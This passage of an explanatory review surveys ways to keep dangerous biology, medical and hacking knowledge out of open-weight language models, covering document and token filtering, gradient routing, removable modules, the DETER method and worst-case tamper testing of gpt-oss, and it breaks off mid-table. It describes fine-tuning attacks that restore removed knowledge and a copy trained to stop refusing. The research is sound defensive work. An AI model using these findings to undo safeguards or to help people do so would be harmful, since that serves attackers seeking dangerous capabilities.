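where P is the number of weights (6.86 billion), D is the number of training tokens (550 billion), and 8.32 is the number of operations per weight and token that they observed in their own runs. This gives about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the filter and applying both stages to all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. About two thirds of that went on the work by Llama 3.3, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat for a larger model.

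### What a filter catches and what it misses

A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that are on the target subject, and its recall is the share of documents on that subject that it flags. *Deep Ignorance* reports 44% precision at 98% recall for its filter.

Suppose such a filter flags 1,000 documents, of which about 440 are target documents and 560 are harmless. The 440 are 98% of all the target documents, so there were about 449 in total (440 ÷ 0.98) and the filter missed about nine. Raising the threshold would keep many of the 560 harmless documents in the training data but would also let in more target documents.

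The harmless share is probably higher in ordinary web text, because a filter's precision falls when its target is rarer, and the target was very common in the team's test documents (10,809 of 30,330). The team also tried the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, which removes a document only if it is more likely than not to be on target. That removed 0.94% of first-phase documents, compared with 8.42% for the strong filter, which uses the keyword list alone. By the classifier's estimates, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless.

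A recall of 98% is also less reassuring when the dataset is large. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the pipeline processed more than 400 million documents. If 1% of them contained the targeted material, a filter with 98% recall would miss about 80,000. That is more than three times the number of proxy papers the team started with, although a model typically learns much less from a web page than from a scientific paper.

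EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because losing almost a tenth of the training text had little effect on the models' general ability. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce the amount of harmless text removed, but they acknowledge that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard exams don't detect.

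### Scores before and after tampering

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original WMDP biology exam, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The team therefore built two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare the options for clues. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

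| Model | WMDP biology, options shown together | WMDP biology, options scored separately | MMLU general exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

On the version of the test that scored each option separately, filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing. On the other version, their scores stayed nine or ten points above that level, possibly because the models still used clues in the options. The team observed no loss of unrelated ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but that exam includes some biology, and the weak filter left the score almost unchanged.

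The unfiltered model had limited knowledge. The team stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the original WMDP biology exam, to save computation for more experiments, and commercial models of similar size are more capable. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a small model. A model with hundreds of times as much training might learn more from the documents the filter misses.

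To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 proxy papers. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they compared theirs with. The test was also severe because the exam questions had come from the same body of papers. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end.

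"Resistance up to 10,000 steps" therefore means that the attack had not closed the whole gap by then, though the models may have learned something. EleutherAI uses the word "resistance" deliberately and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

The 10,000 steps also took little computing in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The researchers have more hope that attackers will struggle to get the data. Creating the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. But the $200,000 also paid for experts to write thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the proxy papers came from PubMed, a public database. Nobody has yet measured how the quality of an attacker's data affects the speed of relearning, so it is unclear how much protection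 this provides.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards any harmless passages in them. It can also miss a short dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document, and short passages can teach a model a good deal. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this example as a reason to filter individual tokens.

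The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which made them too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The researchers therefore used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

The researchers first needed labels for single tokens. They ran a sample of documents through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and identified 600 features associated with medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier.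 The classifier considers the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security.

In ordinary pretraining, every token contributes to the loss that the program tries to reduce. Token filtering leaves out the flagged ones:

L = − Σ (1 − mₜ) · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to it, and mₜ is 1 if the classifier flagged the token and 0 if it didn't. A flagged token adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. The milder version, loss masking, keeps flagged tokens in the text as context for later ones, while the stricter version, removal, replaces them with a placeholder.

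Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. When they varied how much text each filter removed, token filtering also preserved more knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

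The factor of 7,000 overstates how much the models' abilities changed, because the filter acts directly on the quantity that the factor measures. Exams are a fairer test, and the largest models with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. A judge model also rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions at least ten times lower for correctness, while document filtering had a milder effect.

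Token removal was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their largest models on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as the unlearning method RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage was much smaller than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*, which compared filtering with circuit breaking and measured how long a model stayed below the baseline. The benefit of filtering evidently depends on which safeguard it is compared with and how researchers measure it. Larger models also needed fewer fine-tuning tokens relative to their pretraining, whichever safeguard they had, though RMU weakened fastest.

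Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject would be unable to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, however, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token removal may have worked better because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse one part of the missing subject and discuss another.

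Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. The final classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors to its output, even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging far more text and training a larger model on what remains, but more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

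The tests covered models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering worked better on larger models within that range, but the trend could reverse if very large models learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also note that web text comes in many languages and that a fault may not show until the end of a long training run.

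### Text that arrives after training

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but users can later give the model a document, and an AI agent with a search tool can find one itself. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of papers on the proxy subjects and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. Non-experts would find the questions hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models scored little better than chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

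Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. A model with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the summary. But an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model and then supply the documents, and no defence in the study withstood that combination.

The researchers replied in 2025 that a model adds little in such a case, since a person who can search for a document can also read it. This argument was more convincing when models mostly answered questions in a chat window. An agent can now find dozens of papers, compare their methods and work out what to do next, which takes much more skill than reading. A capable model may help people who can get the documents but lack the skill to use them.

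Rathi and Radford instead reply that a model without the dangerous knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a classifier monitoring that reasoning more chances to catch it. This may well be true of a closed model, but someone running an open-weight model at home can leave out the classifier.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. EleutherAI suggests that a company could run a filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive material only when a vetted researcher is using it. This works because the developer controls what the model can look up, and the developer would lose that control by publishing the weights.

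A model that reasons well enough might reconstruct some of the dangerous knowledge that a filter removed, because that knowledge is based on the same general chemistry and biology that make the model useful. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated, but they leave open whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from filtered text. Multiple-choice tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't settle the question, because the model was probably too weak for such a reconstruction.

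### Facts and attitudes

Filtering has been less successful at reducing toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. Pratyush Maini and colleagues, and separately Kenneth Li and colleagues, removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from their models' training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

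O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from Maini's group and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They think this is because the filtering targeted attitudes, which are harder to filter out than facts. A model can learn to be rude or agree to a harmful request from countless ordinary conversations and stories, since neither requires precise information. A technical fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter has a realistic chance of finding most of them.

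This hypothesis is plausible and fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly by filtering facts and attitudes from the same data. It also doesn't cover every case. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has provided durable protection when it covered an entire field of science or engineering, but not a niche topic. A model that still knows the surrounding field may need to learn little more to master the missing topic. If that is the reason, a developer has to choose between a narrow filter that an attacker can easily overcome and a broad one that makes the model less useful to scientists.

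### Coding and hacking

Computer security may be the hardest subject to filter. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and most of that knowledge comes from ordinary programming text. No company that sells a coding model will remove that text. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security among the unsolved problems of data filtering.

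In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security-related material from the training data of a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding material. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar version made without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the scores are shares of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four tasks in five. It also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3.

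The effect may have been modest partly because the filtering came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a phase of further text prediction between pretraining and fine-tuning, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The weights therefore probably still contained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining. Because Moonshot mainly withheld further practice, its result is weak evidence about what filtering from the start would achieve. The comparison also does not measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost points.

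Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard measures marginal risk, so a model can meet it and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 was already well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so its successor could improve without extending that frontier.

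The company also argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model is less useful to those organisations if its developer removes material on finding vulnerabilities from the training data.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Most leading developers filter their training data to some extent, according to Rathi and Radford, but it is hard to learn from their experience. O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had published, by 2025, a precise account of what it removed, how, how much, and with what effect. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and note that missing details make it hard to tell why some filters work and others fail.

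Moonshot's comparison of versions with and without filtering is therefore unusual. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls that part of the announcement frank but points out that it appeared in a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders would learn more from two sets of weights that differ only in whether the training data was filtered. EleutherAI published such sets for its small models, and other researchers can now attack them and study how a lack of knowledge appears in a model's internals. Companies have a commercial reason to reveal less, since details of their training data could help competitors or lead to copyright claims.

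### Biological models

Developers of models that learn from DNA or protein sequences can exclude dangerous organisms by name, which avoids much of the difficulty of classifying text. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model released in 2025, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the model performed poorly on these viruses.

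Outside researchers then tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of those viruses and of others not in the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), found that fine-tuning could recover some excluded knowledge quickly. Even before fine-tuning, they found useful information about the excluded viruses in the model's internal activity.

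These tests measured how well a model predicts sequences and the effects of mutations, a much easier task than designing a working virus. But they suggest that excluding data protects a biological model less than it protects a language model. All life shares much of its molecular machinery, so a model can learn something about a missing virus from the genomes that remain. Many viral genomes are also in public databases, so an attacker would not face the shortage of good data that *Deep Ignorance* partly relies on.

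## Suppressing or isolating dangerous knowledge during pretraining

A data filter discards the dangerous text it catches, but the model still learns from the text it misses. Some researchers have instead kept the caught text and used it during training. One approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but mostly in a small set of weights that the developer deletes before publishing the rest. Another regularly trains the model to predict dangerous text badly, so that an attacker would need more training to teach it the subject later. The experiments range from harmless stand-ins, such as Spanish, to fields with real potential for misuse, such as virology and cybersecurity. The largest model any of these teams trained from scratch has 5 billion weights.

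### Confining a subject to a few weights

Ordinary training spreads what a model learns across nearly all of its weights, so a developer can't simply delete the part that stores knowledge about viruses. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, controls which weights each kind of text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking.

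Their models are stacks of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which draw on earlier words, and a feed-forward layer, whose units then process each token. Before training, the developer reserves a few heads and units in every block for the target subject. In the largest experiment, these were one head out of 32 and 64 units out of 4,096. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and the training program treats each group differently:

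| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Clearly harmless | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

For text on the target subject, the program computes the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for the ordinary weights, so they help predict the text but don't change. For harmless text, the program switches off the reserved weights before the model makes its prediction, so the ordinary weights learn to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This does little damage to the model's performance on other subjects, because the model has already spent part of its training with those weights off.

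The original form of gradient routing blocked gradients at the model's internal activations instead of at its weights, which also disrupted updates to other weights. In a test on Wikipedia, a model trained this way had progressed by the end of training only about as far as a model trained on filtered data had after 20% of its training.

### Why mislabelled text tends to follow

The method has an advantage when the classifier misses a document on the target subject, because of an effect researchers call absorption. Early in training, the labelled text makes the reserved weights good at predicting text on that subject. An unlabelled document on the subject can change any weight, but the reserved weights already contribute much of the prediction, so they receive strong updates. These updates make them still better at the subject, and they then take up more of what the model learns from the next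 unlabelled document.

Shilov and colleagues looked for the effect in a model with 64 million weights. They trained it on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject, then turned off the masking and measured how strongly new text would change each set of weights. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but the two languages changed the ordinary weights by similar amounts. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain the effect, and the researchers suspect that their direction matters too.

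They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

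In this test, the missing labels were spread at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual cases, such as a dangerous passage in an article about something else. Such text may be less similar to the labelled examples, so knowledge learned from it may be less likely to end up in the reserved weights.

### Results on Wikipedia

A more realistic test used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Each article got a single topic label from Wikipedia's own classifier, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. For comparison, the team also trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

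At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also did better on neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, performing like an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. The equivalent reductions were 67% for the strictly filtered model and 7% for the weakly filtered one.

Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training computation (the paper gives both figures). Filtering did not slow it here, and the filtered models ended up slightly better than the unfiltered one at general subjects because they were trained on a larger amount of general text with the same computation.

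The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking took seven times as much text to undo as RMU, but no more than the strict filter and only 8% more than the weak one. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, the masked model resisted retraining for about as long as the weakly filtered one, and at first it relearned biology faster. Masking copes better than filtering with label errors, but there is little sign that it is more resistant to tampering. A developer with an almost perfect classifier would therefore have little reason to use the extra computation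 masking requires. The researchers also expect that users could get around masking, as they can with filtering, by supplying the missing information in the prompt.

### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module, and the developer decides how often it also updates the general weights, which was half the time in the main experiment. Updating the general weights more often makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module.

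That experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A model without a given module did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and regained about as little of the knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned it on roughly half a million tokens. Developers can switch each of the four modules on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

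The group repeated the test with only half the data labeled. It measured the remaining knowledge as the fraction of a full training run an ordinary model would need to predict the removed subjects equally well. The result was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so absorption helped here too. Both figures are high partly because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is general English and the conventions of scientific writing.

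GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The gap between these models and unfiltered ones widened with size. However, Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

### Removable experts in finished models

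Selective gradient masking and GRAM are of no use to a developer whose model is already trained. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge around inside finished models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The Qwen3.5 model in the study has 35 billion weights, with 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the router picks eight at a time. REX has four steps:

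1. The program counts how often the router picks each expert for text on the target subject and for general text. In every layer it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals.
2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Target text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra penalties teach the router to send target text to the copies and other text elsewhere.
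3. The developer deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining weights.
4. The developer puts the copies back, fine-tunes the complete model to follow instructions, and deletes the copies again before publishing.

These are the scores of the Qwen model on the biology part of WMDP:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% |
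| RMU on the original model, nothing deleted | 41.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% |
| The same model with the copies put back | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies in place, then deleted | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned after the deletion | 63.0% |

Putting the copies back raises the score by 48 points, so they clearly hold much of the knowledge. In another model, deleting the same number of experts at random had almost no effect. But deletion alone left the Qwen model at 62.9%, and the further drop to 32.4% came from RMU, whose effects fine-tuning tends to undo.

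Jin and colleagues emphasise that their model's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% during 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. That comparison is relevant to a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it. It is weak evidence about attackers, because the copies were still present during fine-tuning to absorb what the model learned about biology, whereas someone who downloads the published model doesn't have them. The last row of the table is closer to an attacker's situation, and there the score rose to 63.0%.

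In that test, the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary instruction text with the life sciences removed. The model regained 31 points with almost no biology to learn from, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights that a developer would publish. Deletion helped, because the same fine-tuning raised a model with only the light RMU treatment to 78.8%. Still, REX looks more like a better form of unlearning than a substitute for never teaching the model the subject.

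The published version also lost some general ability. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 78.7% on the MMLU exam, compared with 82.2% for the original model. Before fine-tuning, more than half of the loss across the three models tested was in biology and health subjects.

### Publishing one version and keeping the other

All three methods produce a full model and a reduced one that are identical except for the removable part. A developer could therefore publish the reduced model's weights and offer the full one as a closed service to vetted users, such as vaccine laboratories. The public would get most of the benefits of an open-weight model, and the developer would not have to pay for a second training run.

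There is some tradeoff between keeping knowledge in the full model and removing it from the reduced one. With the strictest masking, the full model in the Wikipedia experiment was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change more of the shared weights, that shortfall shrank to 30%, but the reduced model retained more biology. Its shortfall was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. REX had less trouble with this because it starts from a model that already knows the subject. After fine-tuning, its full Qwen model scored 81.7% on WMDP biology, 2.3 points below the original model with the same fine-tuning.

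A simpler way to get two versions is to train one model on filtered data, publish it, and then teach the missing subject to a private copy. Roland and colleagues tested a low-compute form of this, keeping the base model fixed and using the sensitive text to train only a small add-on. With complete labels, it worked about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when half the labels were missing or when several add-ons ran at once. The small amount of sensitive text may also have favoured the add-ons. Still, a developer who trusts its classifier and wants only two versions might reasonably choose this method.

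Either way, the private part becomes worth stealing. In the Qwen model, it consists of eight extra experts per layer, a small fraction of the whole model. Adding them to the reduced model restores nearly all of the missing score. If they leaked, anyone who had already downloaded the reduced model could upgrade it.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. The company has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or used it in any Claude model, and is not sure it ever will. It is also unclear how to fine-tune a GRAM model to follow instructions without blurring the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour learned during fine-tuning, not dangerous knowledge.

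### DETER: training against the subject

Filtering leaves a model as untrained on a subject as any new model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) asked whether a developer could leave the model worse off than a new one. Their method combines filtering with occasional training steps in the opposite direction from normal learning.

The target was medicine, the stand-in that Rathi and Radford had used for token filtering. A classifier scored each document in a large collection of educational web text, and the researchers removed the most medical documents until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. The model trained on the rest. The most medical documents of all, amounting to 5% of tokens, served as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program took one suppression step on them:

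ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ; medical text)

As before, θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. L is the usual loss for predicting text, and ∇L is its gradient. The plus sign reverses the usual direction of the update, so the model gets worse at predicting medical text. The constant c, which sets the strength of the suppression, was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

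The formulas leave out the optimizer, a routine that adjusts each step using a running record of earlier gradients. DETER keeps one record for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When the two shared a record, a test model appeared to lose far more medical knowledge, but fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the additional loss within the first few steps. Sharing a record also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

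Pushing the loss up is an old unlearning technique with a poor reputation, because it tends to damage everything else a model can do. It also gave almost no protection when Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished model with 521 million weights. Undoing it took only 1.06 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they used the technique during pretraining. They suggest that the ordinary steps between suppression steps keep rebuilding useful abilities while suppression works against medical ones. One extra step in 50 adds about 2% to the computation, and the second record increases memory use by a third to a half.

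### How the effect changed with size

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They searched for the settings that reached this level fastest. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
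|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

None of the other methods shows comparable growth, though the exact shape of the trend is uncertain because the researchers pretrained each model only once and used gentler suppression for the largest. DETER reduced general ability only slightly. The largest DETER model was almost as good as the unfiltered one on ordinary text, and its performance on biology fell more, but much less than on medicine.

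In absolute terms, the protection is still very weak. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion tokens in total:

2.09 million ÷ 20,600 million ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

DETER raised the length of the attack from two or three steps to about 51, at 40,960 tokens per step. An attacker still needs only 0.01% as much text as the developer used for pretraining. The share was 0.017% for the smallest model, so the amount of text an attacker needs has grown more slowly than the amount used for pretraining.

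A model can also match the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed papers without regaining its medical knowledge. When the 521-million-weight DETER model reached that point, it was still well behind the unfiltered model on medical exam questions, and further behind than the model with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. At the end, DETER still kept exam scores lower than document filtering did, but token filtering had caught up with it. They propose combining suppression with token filtering but have not yet tested this.

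DETER also depends on good labels in a way that selective gradient masking doesn't. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual. If it wrongly picks a useful document as a negative example, the model trains against material the developer wanted it to learn. The researchers therefore chose negative examples cautiously. About 94% were medical, but those made up only about half of all medical documents.

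The best time to begin suppression depended on what the developer wanted to protect. In the 521-million-weight model, starting 60% of the way through pretraining raised resistance from 13.5 times that of filtering to 16 times, but did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers think that a model may not yet distinguish medicine from neighbouring subjects early in training, and that larger models may learn to do so sooner.

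### Why token counts from different papers don't compare

Token counts from different papers should not be compared directly to judge how strong a safeguard is. Undoing filtering alone took 85 to 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and 0.10 million in the largest DETER model, so filtering looks almost 900 times stronger in the first paper, even though the second paper's model was four times larger. The same comparison would wrongly make selective gradient masking (92 million) look 44 times as strong as DETER (2.09 million).

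Much of the difference probably comes from the model the attacker had to match. In the Wikipedia experiment, that model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles from Wikipedia, and the test used more articles of the same kind. This made it hard to match, and the 92 million tokens amount to about two thirds of its biology training. In the DETER experiment, the model to match had trained on educational web pages, while the test used PubMed papers. A model fine-tuned on PubMed quickly picks up the style and vocabulary of such papers, so it can more easily match a model trained mainly on other kinds of text.

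The attacks also differed. Each fine-tuning step on the Wikipedia models used 260,000 biology tokens, more than the entire attack on the largest filtered model in the other study. Those counts also exclude the equal amount of non-biology text in the mixture. *Deep Ignorance* used a different target, an exam score, and its filtered models had still not caught up after 305 million tokens. The GRAM tests set no target and measured how much a model recovered after training on a fixed amount of text.

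Ratios within one paper are safer if the baseline is clear. Selective gradient masking's factor of seven is relative to RMU on an unfiltered model, while DETER's factor of 20 is relative to filtering. To rank the methods, someone would have to train a model with each on the same data, attack both models in the same way and stop the attacks at the same level of recovered ability. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison with selective gradient masking as future work.

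## Testing an altered copy before deciding to publish

Fine-tuning weakens nearly every safeguard researchers have built into a model's weights, so a developer considering an open release needs to know what its model could do after someone alters it. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this, because developers run them on the version they plan to ship. The developer can get a better estimate by making a private copy as dangerous as possible and testing that copy.

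### What tests of the shipped version miss

OpenAI tested an altered copy of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes several tests, including one with long-answer questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology outscored the experts. The released version's score accurately reflected its behaviour but did not show what the model could do after further training.

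Testers who try to get around a model's refusals often use only prompts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way and found that it may be harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompts well.

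Testing the shipped version gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Testing an altered copy raises that bound but may not reach the maximum, since another attacker might have better data or a better method. Small changes in settings can also decide whether an attack works, so TamperBench ran dozens of trials for each attack. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and one with its safeguards removed widens as models grow, so a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a larger one in the same family.

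### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. By comparison, some attacks in tamper-resistance research cost only tens of dollars. OpenAI acted as the attacker, applying the training system it uses for its own reasoning models to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

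OpenAI trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. It trained other copies for maximum ability in biology and in cybersecurity, and let them use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's safety policy also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level of this ability and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

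They compared the altered copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by manipulating the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get without it.

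### Biology results

The table shows how the biology copy did on OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (what specialists know but rarely write down) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
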